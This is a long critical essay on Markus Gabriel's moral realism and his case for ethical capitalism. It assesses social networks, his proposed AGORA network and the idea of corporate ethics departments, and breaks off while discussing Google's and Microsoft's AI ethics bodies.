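# Markus Gabriel on moral realism, ethical capitalism and AI

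## Gabriel's moral realism and the case for it

Markus Gabriel, born in 1980, is a German philosopher who holds the chair for epistemology and modern and contemporary philosophy at the University of Bonn. He became a professor at 29, as Lüber (2026) notes in *Does the world even exist?*. Three of his books matter most here: *Moral Progress in Dark Times* (2022), published in German in 2020; *Gutes tun* (2024); and *Ethische Intelligenz* (2026). Michael Ebmeyer translated *Gutes tun* into German from an English text that was not published until March 2026, as *Doing Good* (2026).

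Gabriel is a moral realist, which means he holds that some moral statements are true and that thinking otherwise doesn't make them false. Moral realists are usually opposed by relativists, who think right and wrong depend on the standards of a particular time, place or group. Gabriel calls his version New Moral Realism, and the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out its three theses. The first is that there are objective moral facts, independent of anyone's opinion. The second is that human beings can know these facts, and that the central ones are obvious unless propaganda distorts them. The third is that the facts hold at all times and in all places.

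Someone could accept the first thesis and reject the other two. There might be moral facts that nobody can discover, or moral facts that applied in ancient Sparta but not in modern Bonn. Gabriel needs all three theses because he wants people, and eventually companies, to act on the facts.

### A drowning child and a cold beer

In *Gutes tun*, Gabriel introduces moral facts with an example. You are standing by a swimming pool, and a toddler is about to drown in the shallow water. You could easily get there in time, but your ice-cold beer will be lukewarm if you help the child first. Practically everyone knows at once that you should save the child.

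Whoever thinks they must save the child has what Gabriel calls a moral attitude: a judgement about what someone should do, resting on rules that claim to hold for everybody. A person who thinks the beer may come first has a moral attitude too. It is just the wrong one. (Peter Singer made a drowning child famous in 1972, in an argument that rich people owe the distant poor far more than they give. Gabriel wants something more modest from the child, namely that moral answers can be right or wrong at all.)

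He then changes the case in two ways. First, he replaces the people. Any other child in the water would still need saving by any other capable person at the edge, so the obligation doesn't depend on who they are. Gabriel also replaces the child with a puppy, a non-venomous snake and a bee, and thinks we should save them too if we can do so without endangering ourselves. Second, he imagines that a majority votes against the rescue. The bystander must still pull the child out, so the vote wasn't what made the rescue right. Gabriel says the same about religion, ethnic identity, political leaning and culture.

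Gabriel therefore defines a fact as a correct answer to a meaningful question. He wrote the passage in Montreal, so the question of whether he was in Canada had a correct answer, and it was a fact that he was. A fact is moral when it concerns a situation in which it makes sense to ask what the people involved must or must not do, unconditionally. In the pool example, that question makes sense, and the correct answer is "save the child."

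This is a very undemanding notion of a fact, which helps Gabriel because he doesn't have to posit ghostly moral objects. But it also means that the example proves less than it seems to. Plenty of philosophers who reject moral realism agree that "save the child" is the correct answer. R. M. Hare, for one, took moral judgements to be prescriptions that a speaker must be willing to extend to everyone in the same position. His theory passes the swapping test without any moral facts. The vote rules out one possible source of the obligation, but it doesn't rule out others, such as the attitudes people would have after careful reflection.

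*Towards a New Enlightenment* (Gabriel, Horn and colleagues, 2022), a discussion paper Gabriel wrote with six co-authors, makes his position more precise. It defines a moral fact as a true answer to the question of what one ought to do "simply in virtue of our shared humanity". The paper calls such facts objective but denies that they are wholly independent of minds. Similarly, whether you are in pain depends on your mind but not on other people's opinions. Gabriel defends the claim that moral facts are independent of opinion, which is weaker than the claim that they are independent of minds.

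### Values, value concepts and the right description

Gabriel thinks moral facts are obvious, and he explains disagreement over issues such as abortion by distinguishing values from value concepts. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece, he holds that there are only three values: good, neutral and evil, or what morality requires, permits and forbids. They are universal and need no justification from God or evolution. Value concepts are concrete moral claims, such as that providing an abortion is wrong or that gay sex is permissible, and they can be mistaken.

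So two societies that disagree about abortion don't have different values in Gabriel's sense. They share the same three categories but sort abortion differently. This reconciles his universalism with moral disagreement, but it also means that a society could sort everything wrongly and still have the universal values, since the substance of a moral view lies entirely in how it sorts things.

Sorting is hard because moral rules have exceptions. The rule "It is wrong to lie", for example, seems to fail when a murderer asks where your friend is hiding. Gabriel replies that the real moral facts concern situations, not general rules of this sort, and that one can see what to do in a situation only by describing it correctly. He calls the difficulty of finding the right description the hard descriptive problem of ethics.

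In a chapter title in *Moral Progress in Dark Times*, Gabriel claims that there are moral facts but no ethical dilemmas. A dilemma, in the strict sense, is a case in which someone must do each of two things but cannot do both. If every properly described situation has a correct answer, there are no such cases, and apparent dilemmas are situations that people haven't yet described well enough.

The case of the murderer at the door shows how this works in practice, and why it can look suspicious. Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer looking for his victim. According to Przyłębski (2023), in a hostile Polish review titled *Postęp moralny w czasach mrocznych*, Gabriel rescues Kant's ban by redefining a lie as an untruth that benefits the person who tells it. Sending the murderer the wrong way brings you no benefit, so it isn't a lie. Przyłębski finds this peculiar, with some reason.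 By the same definition, a witness who commits perjury for a friend's sake and gains nothing wouldn't be lying either. Although the definition gives the right result about the murderer, this strange result about perjury suggests that Gabriel fitted it to the answer he already wanted.

The claim about dilemmas is harder to defend in a different case, where two children are drowning at opposite ends of the pool and you can reach only one. A better description of the situation won't help, because you already know everything relevant. Gabriel could say that the moral fact is "save one of them" and that the choice between them is neutral. That is coherent, although many people would feel that the rescuer had failed the second child. Gabriel and colleagues also write of dilemmas that arise when people apply a norm. The two texts are consistent only if these dilemmas come from uncertainty, so that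 each has a correct answer that the person facing it hasn't found.

### Moral progress and what stands in its way

On this view, moral progress is "becoming better at recognizing what we should and shouldn't do", in Gabriel's words as quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Mostly this happens when people uncover moral facts that were partly hidden. One consequence, which Gabriel states in a section heading, is that beating children was never good, not even in 1880. Parents who thought otherwise in 1880 were wrong about the same moral facts that hold today, and their descendants discovered the error.

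Gabriel's more recent examples of progress include animal rights and same-sex marriage, according to Przyłębski. The reviewer in The Conversation reports that Gabriel also counts the response to the coronavirus, because most people accepted lockdowns for a moral reason, to protect the vulnerable and the hospitals.

Gabriel thinks fake news, political manipulation, propaganda and ideology hide the moral facts, and that the internet has made all of them worse. He also blames three philosophical views: relativism, the belief that all knowledge is scientific or technical, and the picture of human beings as nothing more than animals or economic actors. People who accept that picture stop expecting moral questions to have answers, so they stop looking for them.

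This view risks explaining away any disagreement, because it holds that the facts are obvious and that something blinds the people who miss them. Each side of the abortion debate can use it against the other. Gabriel partly avoids this problem, because in his second thesis he calls only the central facts obvious, and Gabriel and colleagues say that many moral facts are not obvious to individuals or groups. But this limits the obvious facts to those people can recognize without a philosopher's help.

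Gabriel's programme, the New Enlightenment, builds on this account of progress. In *Gutes tun*, he argues that modern societies relied on a promise that life would keep getting better if they combined scientific and technical progress with economic growth and liberal democracy. He thinks the promise has failed because moral progress stopped being part of the arrangement, and his evidence includes climate change and extreme poverty. The New Enlightenment would again tie moral progress to the ways societies produce goods, services and wealth. He wants to do this through radical reform rather than revolution, so his theory of moral facts leads to a proposal for ethical capitalism.

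### Does the argument hold?

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic is broadly sympathetic but finds a large gap in Gabriel's case. Gabriel concentrates on rebutting objections to realism, especially relativist ones, and then takes realism at face value, with little support beyond common sense. He doesn't explain what makes moral claims true or how people come to know them. The reviewer adds that this may not matter much in a book meant to restore public confidence in moral debate.

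People trust their eyes until they have a reason not to, and one might reasonably extend the same trust to the judgement that a child needs saving. This works less well for contested judgements, because other thoughtful people see the opposite, which is a reason for doubt.

The reviewer in The Conversation is harsher. They find the book's aims admirable but say that it rambles and takes on too many issues, that its proposed enlightenment is too optimistic, and that Gabriel never adequately explains his realism. They find only one argument for it, a thought experiment that Gabriel calls the Day of Judgement. In it, you stand before God, who praises you for every bad thing you have done and condemns you for every good one. You would find the verdict incomprehensible and conclude that this being was a demon, not God. Gabriel infers that moral facts are largely obvious to us.

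The argument resembles the imaginary vote at the pool. A majority couldn't make it right to let the child drown, and neither could God. This is decent evidence that people don't think of morality as a set of orders from an authority, but it isn't evidence that their judgements match a fact, since anyone with firm moral attitudes, whatever their origin, would recoil from a judge who reversed them.

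Gabriel has the beginnings of a more direct argument, though not in the book these reviewers read. Gabriel and colleagues borrow from Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who derives moral standards from what it takes to be an agent. Acting on reasons requires working bodily and mental faculties, other people, basic political rights and a habitable environment. Anyone who acts already relies on these goods, so can't coherently treat them as worthless. The conditions of human agency would then help to explain why there are moral facts. *Moralische Tatsachen* (Gabriel, 2025), a 463-page defence of realism published after both reviews, seems to develop a similar idea. Its publisher describes the moral facts as facts about us as free, minded beings who live by some idea of who we are.

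This argument does answer the complaint that he defends nothing directly, but it has a well-known weakness. Even if I must value the conditions of my own agency, it doesn't follow that I must value those of someone else, such as the child in the pool. The swapping test is supposed to close that gap, but a determined egoist will refuse to swap. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Gabriel's remark, reported in The Conversation, that moral facts are justified "by themselves".

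Przyłębski also asks what we check moral facts against, since we check ordinary facts against physical reality. He suspects that the answer is whatever the ethicist has in his head. Gabriel can draw on his older work to reply. Lüber describes his theory that things exist in many separate domains, or "fields of sense", with no single world containing them all. An equation exists in the field of mathematics, and nobody asks mathematicians to check it against physical objects. By the same reasoning, it is a mistake to demand a physical test for moral facts. But in this theory unicorns exist too, in the field of mythology, so Gabriel still needs a separate argument that morality is more like mathematics than like mythology.

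The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic notes that Gabriel offers no real advice on solving the descriptive problem, and calls this disappointing. The best reply again comes from Gabriel and colleagues, who assign this task to the humanities. Historians, anthropologists and literary scholars describe how different people experience the same situation. Comparing many such descriptions exposes the blind spots in each, and every conclusion stays open to correction. Gabriel and his colleagues would reject the demand for a formula, because they deny that any calculus could replace discussion about the right ends.

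That tells us who should work on the problem and roughly how, but not when they are done or how to choose between two well-informed descriptions that support opposite conclusions. Gabriel's treatment of race shows the difficulty. He argues that races don't exist, that special rights for racial groups therefore rest on a fiction, and that the goal should be colour-blindness. The reviewer in The Conversation answers that racism exists even if race doesn't, and can't see how the argument helps with the disadvantages racism has left behind. The critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests Gabriel could say that an oppressed group is united by its members' experience of oppression, not their skin colour. Under that description the group is real and may well have claims. All three start from the same biology, but the practical result depends on which description one picks.

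Hanno Sauer, a philosopher at Utrecht University, believes in moral progress as firmly as Gabriel does, but in *Moral Teleology* (2023) he denies that it needs moral facts. He points out that wheels have improved since prehistory without becoming more true. Morality might likewise improve by getting better at something it does, such as securing cooperation. The realist Michael Huemer attributes the liberal trends of the past three centuries, such as the decline of slavery and torture, to people shedding their biases and coming to see the moral truth. Sauer objects that people have been reasoning, and arguing against bias, for much longer than three centuries. He prefers an explanation that doesn't rely on moral facts, in which the medieval church's rules on marriage broke up tight kinship networks and made people readier to cooperate with strangers.

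Gabriel can reply that explaining what caused a change doesn't explain why it was for the better. One of Sauer's own examples supports this reply. Under an ancient reading of "an eye for an eye", a man whose daughter had been raped could have the rapist's daughter raped in return. Later law punished only the offender. Sauer uses this example against philosophers who equate progress with problem-solving, because it is unclear what problem the reform solved, other than that the old rule was morally wrong. A realist would say that the reform corrected that moral wrong.

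Sauer's main argument concerns convergence. Realists often say that moral facts explain why societies converge on the same values. Sauer answers that there is no convergence to explain, because people everywhere already agree on the basics. He thinks this agreement counts against realism, because where there are real facts to discover, as in physics, a few experts know things that most people don't, and disagreement is wide. But Gabriel modeled moral facts on the fact that he was in Canada, which is easy to know, rather than on a law of physics. Sauer himself grants that simple observations also meet with little disagreement, so near-universal agreement about drowning children doesn't undermine Gabriel's view.

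Sauer's and Gabriel's positions are closer than their labels suggest. Sauer rejects facts that are independent of minds, but Gabriel doesn't claim that moral facts are fully independent of them. Sauer thinks that successful moral innovations track legitimate human interests, while Gabriel traces moral facts to our shared humanity. They still disagree about what makes it true that beating children was wrong in 1880. A company doesn't have to settle that question to work out what it ought to do, but it does have to settle how to describe its own situation, and Gabriel gives it the least help with that.

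## Ethical capitalism and the case of social networks

Gabriel thinks that companies can and should earn their profit by acting on moral facts. His slogan in *Gutes tun* is that the business of business is to do good and to profit from it. He contrasts this with an older slogan, "the business of business is business", which he attributes to the economist Milton Friedman.

Many people credit Friedman with those words, but his best-known statement of the view, a 1970 essay in the New York Times Magazine, is more careful. He wrote that a business should increase its profits while staying within the rules of the game, meaning open competition without deception or fraud. In his view, legislators write the rules, and a manager who spends the shareholders' money on a good cause is in effect taxing them without a vote. He had no objection to a company that treats its staff well because this pays.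 So he and Gabriel disagree only about cases where doing good costs money, which Gabriel's slogan does not address.

Gabriel wants to reform capitalism but keep it. He credits it with freeing billions of people from extreme poverty, and thinks it is partly responsible for the freedom to criticise it. Companies, in his view, should accept state regulation and also regulate themselves. He wants ethics both to restrain markets and to help companies find products that meet people's real needs. One of his examples is the airship, which people in the aircraft industry told him could replace some flights at a good profit. Another is a meat-free dish that wins customers because it tastes better. The restaurant would still serve meat, since Gabriel dislikes moralising and wants people to be free to choose.

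The menu is a convenient example because the diner enjoys the better dish, but a driver can't tell from driving a car how a mining company treated the people who dug up the metals for its battery.

Gabriel draws on Colin Mayer, an emeritus professor of management at Oxford, for the economic side of his argument. The two have worked together on several projects, and Mayer's *Capitalism and Crises* inspired Gabriel's book. Mayer believes that a moral law could guide the reform of capitalism. In his formula, business should produce profitable solutions to the problems of people and planet, and shouldn't profit from producing problems. Gabriel emphasizes the first half more, though his main thought experiment depends on the second.

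### The firms Good and Evil

Gabriel asks his readers to imagine two firms, Evil and Good, that both make a lot of money and have about the same revenue. Evil severely damages the environment and exploits its workers. Good's employees are healthy and content, its products do little harm to the environment, and it helps different ways of life coexist where it operates. It also invests a large part of its profit in other companies with a social purpose. Gabriel expects everyone to consider Good the better firm.

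Gabriel connects this preference with Kant's idea of the highest good, in which people are happy because they deserve to be. He believes that people in all cultures and periods have shared the intuition that it is better to become happy this way than by acting wickedly, and he wants to use it as a guide for improving institutions.

It's hard to disagree that Good is the better firm, and people would like it to win. But Gabriel's example doesn't show that it can, because he assumes that the two firms make equal profits, which is exactly what a sceptic doubts. Suppose Evil cuts its costs by a tenth by dumping waste in a river. It can then undercut Good's prices or expand faster, and customers who consider Good the better firm may still buy from Evil.

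Kant saw the same difficulty. He thought nothing in nature guarantees that virtue leads to happiness, and concluded that we have to postulate a God who brings the two together. Gabriel needs something in the market to play the role that God plays in Kant's argument.

Gabriel says the two firms are equally profitable by conventional accounting, which doesn't properly count environmental destruction and exploitation. Better accounts would make Evil look worse, but its owners still wouldn't pay for the river until a tax, a lawsuit or a binding rule forced them to. On this reading, the example supports Mayer's wish to stop companies from profiting by causing problems, but not the claim that good companies already do better.

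Gabriel also writes that long-term, sustainable and therefore "true" economic success depends on doing good, and the publisher of his English edition calls ethical business "economically smarter". If a tobacco company that has made money for a century doesn't count as a "true" success, no counterexample can refute the claim, but the claim also gives an investor no reason to prefer Good.

### What the evidence on profit supports

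Comparing responsible companies with irresponsible ones isn't enough to show whether responsibility improves financial performance, because rich companies can afford to be generous. In *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?*, Caroline Flammer (2015) instead compared American companies where a shareholder proposal on social or environmental issues narrowly passed with those where one narrowly failed. The outcome of such a close vote is nearly random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. A narrow pass raised the company's share price by about 1.8% on the day of the vote, and its later accounts also improved.

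In *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?*, Alex Edmans (2011) followed the companies on an annual list of the 100 best American employers from 1984 to 2009. Their shares returned 3.5 percentage points a year more than a standard risk model predicted, and 2.1 points more than shares in the same industries.

Both results favour Gabriel, within limits. Flammer's covers proposals on which shareholders were almost evenly split, and may not apply to a reform that would force a company to give up its main product. Edmans studied the treatment of employees, where the firm gets much of the benefit. Some kinds of vice also seem to be profitable for shareholders. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies beat comparable shares. They think this happens because many institutions refuse to own these shares, which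 keeps the price low for other investors.

Gabriel's best example of a company that profits from doing good is Tesla. It made electric cars attractive, technically workable at scale and commercially viable, and so may help against climate change. But he doesn't think this makes Tesla a good company overall. He objects to its working conditions, its batteries and the exploitative mining of rare earths, and he says its chief executive, Elon Musk, is anything but a saint.

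Regulation also helped Tesla. In 2020, its first full year of profit, it took in $1.58 billion by selling emission credits to other carmakers, more than twice its net income of $721 million. Those credits had value only because governments required carmakers to cut emissions. The law had made the cleaner product profitable, which is roughly what the firm Good needs.

The economist Diane Coyle seems to read Gabriel this way. In her endorsement of the English edition of his book, she says that the progress he describes depends on reforming "the structures of business and markets", not on changing human nature. William Milberg, an economist at the New School in New York, praises the book for rejecting both right-wing populism and the narrow economic focus of the Marxist left. Mayer also endorses it. But these are jacket endorsements, and Mayer's work inspired the book, so they count for less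 than an independent review would.

### Facebook, Twitter and a forecast without a date

Social networks are Gabriel's main case of an industry that made money and did harm. He thinks Facebook, Twitter, WhatsApp, Snapchat and TikTok have each helped to dismantle democracy, because they let governments and private groups spread lies and manipulate elections. He argues that Facebook first grew rich on an ethical promise to connect distant friends and make the world freer. But anyone can use a network, including opponents of moral progress and terrorists looking for recruits, and he thinks the failure of the Arab Spring already showed this.

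Gabriel's complaint about Twitter is slightly different in that its users felt close to the news while mostly reading one another's opinions. He considers the company's earlier efforts against fake news half-hearted, and thinks that Musk, who bought it in 2022 and renamed it X, then let all the same problems return in the name of free speech.

Gabriel concludes that social networks will eventually fail unless they build moral progress and legal oversight into their products. He says he had been predicting the failure of Facebook and Twitter since about 2015, and that it came faster than he expected.

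For Facebook, Gabriel's evidence is that the company renamed itself Meta in 2021, partly in response to whistleblowers and public criticism, and that it turned to AI after falling profits and layoffs. He leaves out that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, chose the new name to announce a bet on virtual worlds, which lost a great deal of money. So the falling profits and layoffs had at least one cause unrelated to ethics.

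Meta recovered. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reports revenue of $64.6 billion for July to September 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. An average of 3.64 billion people a day used its apps, up 3%. Net income rose from $2.71 billion to $9.86 billion, although a one-time tax charge of nearly $16 billion had lowered the earlier figure.

Operating income, which is measured before tax, fell by 37% to $13 billion, according to Meta (2026). Without a $9.89 billion charge, it would have risen by about 11%. In August Meta had reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 American states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, as Veiga reports.

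Gabriel could fairly cite the settlement as a case of a company paying for ignoring a moral fact. But it was state governments that collected the money, while users and advertisers stayed. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese site DoNews, reports that Meta showed 10% more advertisements than a year before and charged 14% more for each. Gabriel (2026) himself says, in an extract from *Ethische Intelligenz* that the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung printed in January, that fines change very little about the big technology companies' conduct because the companies' economic potential is so much larger. If Meta is to fail, then, something other than fines has to cause it, and its customers show no sign of leaving.

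One of Gabriel's remedies is for companies to spend a considerable part of their profits on research into the side effects of their business models, which he expects to raise sales and improve the world. Facebook did some of this research, and its own staff found that Instagram made many teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The public learned of this in 2021 only because Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked the documents. The research described the harm accurately, but the company did well commercially without acting on it.

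Gabriel grants that Meta's turn to AI lifted its share price at first, but he now expects "total failure" unless the company aligns its new systems with ethical insights and norms. The results so far are mixed. Veiga reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up accounts for Muse, the AI agent Meta launched in August. But Yang puts Meta's capital spending for the quarter at $34.9 billion and its free cash flow, the cash left after such investment, at minus $2.1 billion. If the AI business fails, the reason could easily be that it cost too much.

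It would be hard to tell whether Gabriel's forecast had failed, because it has no date and he doesn't say how ethical the AI systems would have to be. If Meta is still prospering in 2035, he can answer that it will collapse later or that its AI turned out to be ethical enough.

His prediction about Twitter has held up much better. Gabriel named the company years in advance, and it lost about two-thirds of its advertising income after loosening its rules. X earned $367 million from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, against $1.08 billion in the same quarter of 2022, before Musk bought it. Kirkland (2026), in *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz*, adds that the latest figure was $83 million lower than a year earlier, though slightly up on the previous quarter.

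Yet X has survived. It now belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which counts it as part of its AI business and barely mentions it in its results, so outsiders can't easily see whether it makes a profit. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the AI business took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter, partly from leasing out computing power. An owner with that much other income can keep a network running after many of its advertisers have left. This is awkward for Gabriel, who expects commercial failure to remove the networks that damage democracy.

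### AGORA

Gabriel also proposes a replacement, which he calls AGORA after the marketplace of a Greek city. He says there is no reason not to build it at once. It would be a private company whose aim is to improve democratic debate. It would detect and delete hate speech, and use AI models to advise users on how to phrase their posts politely. It would work with established news organisations to ensure reliable reporting. Users would get a share of the profit in proportion to the data they produce. Political scientists, cultural scholars, journalists and ethicists would design and keep updating the system with the software developers, starting from research on what went wrong with existing networks.

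The advice on wording is the feature with the best evidence, which comes from Twitter. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Matthew Katsaros and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in which Twitter asked some users to think again before they posted something offensive. Those users posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group. The effect is small, but the measure was simple, and a modern language model that suggests a better sentence might do more.

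The profit share looks weaker. Gabriel says that AGORA should take internet addiction into account and shouldn't make its money mainly from its users' attention. But if it pays people in proportion to the data they produce, it rewards them for spending more time on it. The sums would be small, too. If Meta had handed out its entire net income for the third quarter of 2026, each daily user would have received about $2.70. AGORA would presumably earn less per user, since it would give up the most lucrative source of income, and Gabriel doesn't settle what would replace it.

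Gabriel expects AGORA to succeed in Europe if many of the strong national news organisations build it together. He sees a gap in the market for a product of high moral quality. But people join a network mainly because other people are on it, so a new one has almost nothing to offer at first, however well its ethicists have designed it. Mastodon, an ad-free network that Eugen Rochko started in Germany in 2016, had its best chance to grow when Musk took over Twitter. It reached about 2.5 million monthly active users in late 2022, then fell to about 1.8 million within weeks.

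A closer test began in 2026. W Social, a Swedish start-up, announced a European rival to X in January and opened it in June, at first by invitation, according to AFP's *W marks the X-spot* (2026). In *The European social network for verified humans*, the company promises to operate under European law, store data in Europe and verify that all its users are human. It built the network on the AT Protocol, an open standard that the American network Bluesky also uses. People on different services can therefore read each other's posts, which should make it less of a problem that a new network starts with few users.

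Like AGORA, W is private, European and meant to restore trust, but it relies on identity checks, whereas Gabriel relies on moderation and editorial partners. The checks caused trouble immediately. Reuter (2026), in *Warum W Social mehr kalter Kaffee als heißer Scheiß ist*, a comment for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, advised against joining a network that requires a passport to sign up. In October, Heer (2026), in *W Social Makes Verified Users’ Personal Details Visible on the Open Web*, reported a finding by the writer Elena Rossini that W was publishing verified users' names, nationalities and approximate birthdays in plain text. W disputes that framing.

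The blogger Pallenberg (2026), in *W Social Netzwerk*, makes more serious accusations. He alleges that W fakes its engagement figures, that it hosts neo-Nazi graphics and blocklists aimed at LGBTQ accounts, and that its managers support all this. Nobody seems to have confirmed these claims, and he is openly hostile. His charge that little happens on W is easier to check. Around the end of September, W Social's home page showed its own posts welcoming a regional bank and a nursing service, with 31 and 21 likes. A post there by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had 458. One page on one day is weak evidence, and a network a few months old may still grow. But nothing about W so far suggests that Europeans were waiting for a more trustworthy network and will move once they have one.

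### Would AGORA police opinion?

Critics could object that a network that deletes hate speech and corrects people's tone will police opinion, and Gabriel's moral realism strengthens that objection. Suppose one user writes that abortion is murder, and another replies that everyone who opposes abortion hates women. AGORA's staff would have to decide whether either post is hate speech, and their decision would depend on how they describe it. An ethicist who believes the moral question has a correct answer, and that propaganda keeps people from seeing it, may be quicker to delete a post than one who thinks reasonable people differ.

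Gabriel has several possible answers. AGORA would be a private company, so people who disliked its rules could leave. No network is neutral anyway, since X and Facebook already decide which posts people see, with less concern for the quality of debate. He also insists in *Gutes tun* that people can be wrong about what is good, which is a reason for moderators to be cautious. Writing about AI more generally, he says the aim is the ability to shape technology, not control.

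The first answer gets weaker as AGORA becomes more successful. If it became the main place where Europeans argue about politics, leaving would mean giving up a large part of public life. He could address most of the worry by having AGORA delete only what is already illegal, give reasons for each deletion, and let users appeal to someone outside the company. For everything else, AGORA would only offer advice, which users could ignore.

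Even the advice can do some harm. A tenant whose landlord has cheated her may have good reason to be rude about him in public, and if the software keeps suggesting politer wording, readers may not realise how badly he behaved.

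## Ethics departments inside technology companies

AGORA would employ ethicists from the day it opened. Gabriel wants existing companies to hire them too. The first practical proposal in *Doing Good* appears in a chapter called "The CPO and the Ethics Department", where CPO stands for Chief Philosophy Officer. According to the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2024), he and his colleagues in Bonn have been experimenting with the idea of this post. The officer would lead an interdisciplinary team and answer the question of what the company is actually doing, which tends to get lost in a complicated business.

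This is again the hard descriptive problem of ethics, now in a company. In 2012 someone at Facebook could have said that the company connected friends, that it sold advertising, or that it rewarded whatever kept people looking at a screen. All three descriptions were true, but they raise different moral questions, and the people who sold the advertising had little reason to dwell on the last one.

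Gabriel (2023), in *倫理的資本主義を目指して* ("Towards ethical capitalism"), an essay for the magazine of the Japanese business federation Keidanren, would give this work to teams in which philosophers, other humanities scholars and social scientists work as equals with practitioners who know what consumers and producers experience. The teams would study prototypes of new products and assess the choices open to management. Gabriel doesn't think it is enough to leave ethical decisions to well-informed, responsible executives, because the moral facts in complex business dealings aren't always obvious. He asks, for example, whether social media companies should have foreseen the threat to democracy.

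A compliance office checks whether a company obeys the law and its own rules. Gabriel's teams would also ask what the company should do where no rule exists, and they would look for ways to earn money by doing it. An outside advisory board could ask the same questions, but it would typically meet a few times a year and see what management chose to show it.

Gabriel explains what the CPO should find out much more clearly than what powers the CPO would have. Neither the newspaper's account nor the Keidanren essay makes clear whether the CPO could stop a product, who could dismiss the CPO, or whether the CPO's pay would depend on profits. Many people with "chief" in their title can only advise, even though the word suggests a position close to the chief executive.

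Other supporters of the idea propose no greater powers for the CPO. Voegtlin and Girard-Guerraud, two professors at Audencia Business School in France, write that some Silicon Valley companies already have in-house philosophers, who act as a mix of life coach, consultant and strategist. They would have a CPO help write guidelines for recommendation algorithms such as YouTube's and advise the board on the moral effects of its strategy. They expect the CPO to struggle to be heard in companies driven mainly by profit, as corporate social responsibility managers did.

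They also want business schools to teach future managers philosophy, so that nobody has to "serve as their conscience" later. This worry is reasonable for any ethics department, because once a company has ethicists, its engineers and salespeople may assume that ethics is someone else's job. The economist John Kay, whom the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung quotes in the same article, thinks a company's success comes from a culture that all its employees sustain, not from a charismatic leader. If that is also true of a company's morals, hiring one more executive won't change them much.

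### Companies as moral laboratories

Gabriel's deeper reason for putting philosophers into companies is that he thinks people discover moral facts there. In *Gutes tun* he calls companies "laboratories for moral innovations", and the extract from *Ethische Intelligenz* applies the phrase to both start-ups and technology giants. Companies create and change the conditions in which people live, so they deal directly with the situations that moral facts are about. He cites the German constitution, which states that property entails obligations, and reads this as an opportunity for business rather than a burden.

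This view has some merit. Nobody in 1995 could have worked out by reasoning alone what an endless feed of videos would do to a fourteen-year-old. Twitter's test of a prompt asking users to reconsider offensive posts came close to a laboratory experiment.

But companies can also experiment on people in the bad sense. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users without asking them, to test whether the mood of their friends' posts affected the mood of their own. When the results appeared in a scientific journal in 2014, many people were angry, and the journal's editor published a note of concern about the lack of consent.

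A laboratory also needs a way to find out that a hypothesis is false. Sales figures can't do this for a moral hypothesis, since the firm Evil has good sales too. *望ましい未来社会の創造に向けて* ("Towards creating a desirable future society"), a conversation between Gabriel and Tokura, then chairman of Keidanren, comes closer to a method. Gabriel suggests that the humanities should study how value judgements work in different cultures, and which of them are shared by all people and which are local. Companies would then adjust their business models to the findings.

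That would give an ethics department some definite work. But a map of value judgements is a map of opinions, and on Gabriel's own theory opinions don't settle what is right. An American bank that studied attitudes in 1960 would probably have found wide support for requiring a married woman to get her husband's signature when she applied for a loan. Gabriel could answer that comparing many cultures would have exposed this as a prejudice. He may be right, but then the department must be free to report that the company's customers are wrong while also helping the company sell to them.

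The ethicists can also be wrong. In the Keidanren essay, Gabriel imagines a social network where people cannot insult each other because algorithms or filters change the tone of their messages. This goes well beyond AGORA's advice on wording. A good ethics department should probably reject software that rewrites what one person says to another, perhaps without either of them noticing.

### The deep-IN Academy

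The Keidanren essay ends by urging academics to become business consultants. Gabriel did so himself in September 2025, when he founded the deep-IN Academy for Deep Innovation, a company the University of Bonn (2025) announced as a spin-off. It has three parts: conferences where business people meet researchers, management consulting with a philosophical perspective, and a "social knowledge network" named deep-IN sight. Users would enter what they know, and talking AI avatars would pass it on to others. The university expected the network to launch in spring 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. The announcement named no clients and, since the company was new, reported no results.

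Gabriel now sells the service he recommends. This doesn't make his arguments worse, but his claim that ethical advice raises profits is also advertising, and a company thinking of hiring him should want evidence from someone with no stake in the answer.

Gabriel uses a bakery to explain the consulting. His team would help it work out how to make healthy bread that also tastes very good and therefore sells well, which benefits both the bakery and its customers. As with the meat-free dish in *Gutes tun*, nobody has to give anything up. A harder client would be a bakery that makes most of its money from sugary pastries sold outside a school. The consultant might think of a better pastry. If there isn't one, honest advice would cost the client money, and the client might not hire the consultant again.

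### What happened at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Technology companies have already tried several ways of getting advice on ethics and safety. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI. One was Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford. The council was supposed to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. It had no power to block anything.

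Over 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council because of her positions on transgender people, immigration and climate change. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met, and said it was "going back to the drawing board".

The episode shows how much depends on who picks the ethicists, though not whether Google would have listened to them, since the council never gave any advice. Google had wanted a range of political views, but many of its employees thought James's views should have disqualified her. Gabriel might say that there is a fact about who was right, but someone in the company still has to appoint the ethicists. Under his proposal, that would presumably be management, whose decisions the ethicists are meant to examine.

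Microsoft's ethics and society team was much closer to what Gabriel has in mind. It had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to the technology newsletter Platformer, which reported the team's closure in March 2023. A separate office at Microsoft wrote the company's principles for responsible AI, and the team helped product developers apply them. A former member told Platformer that people would read the principles and not know what they meant for their own work, which is another example of the descriptive problem.

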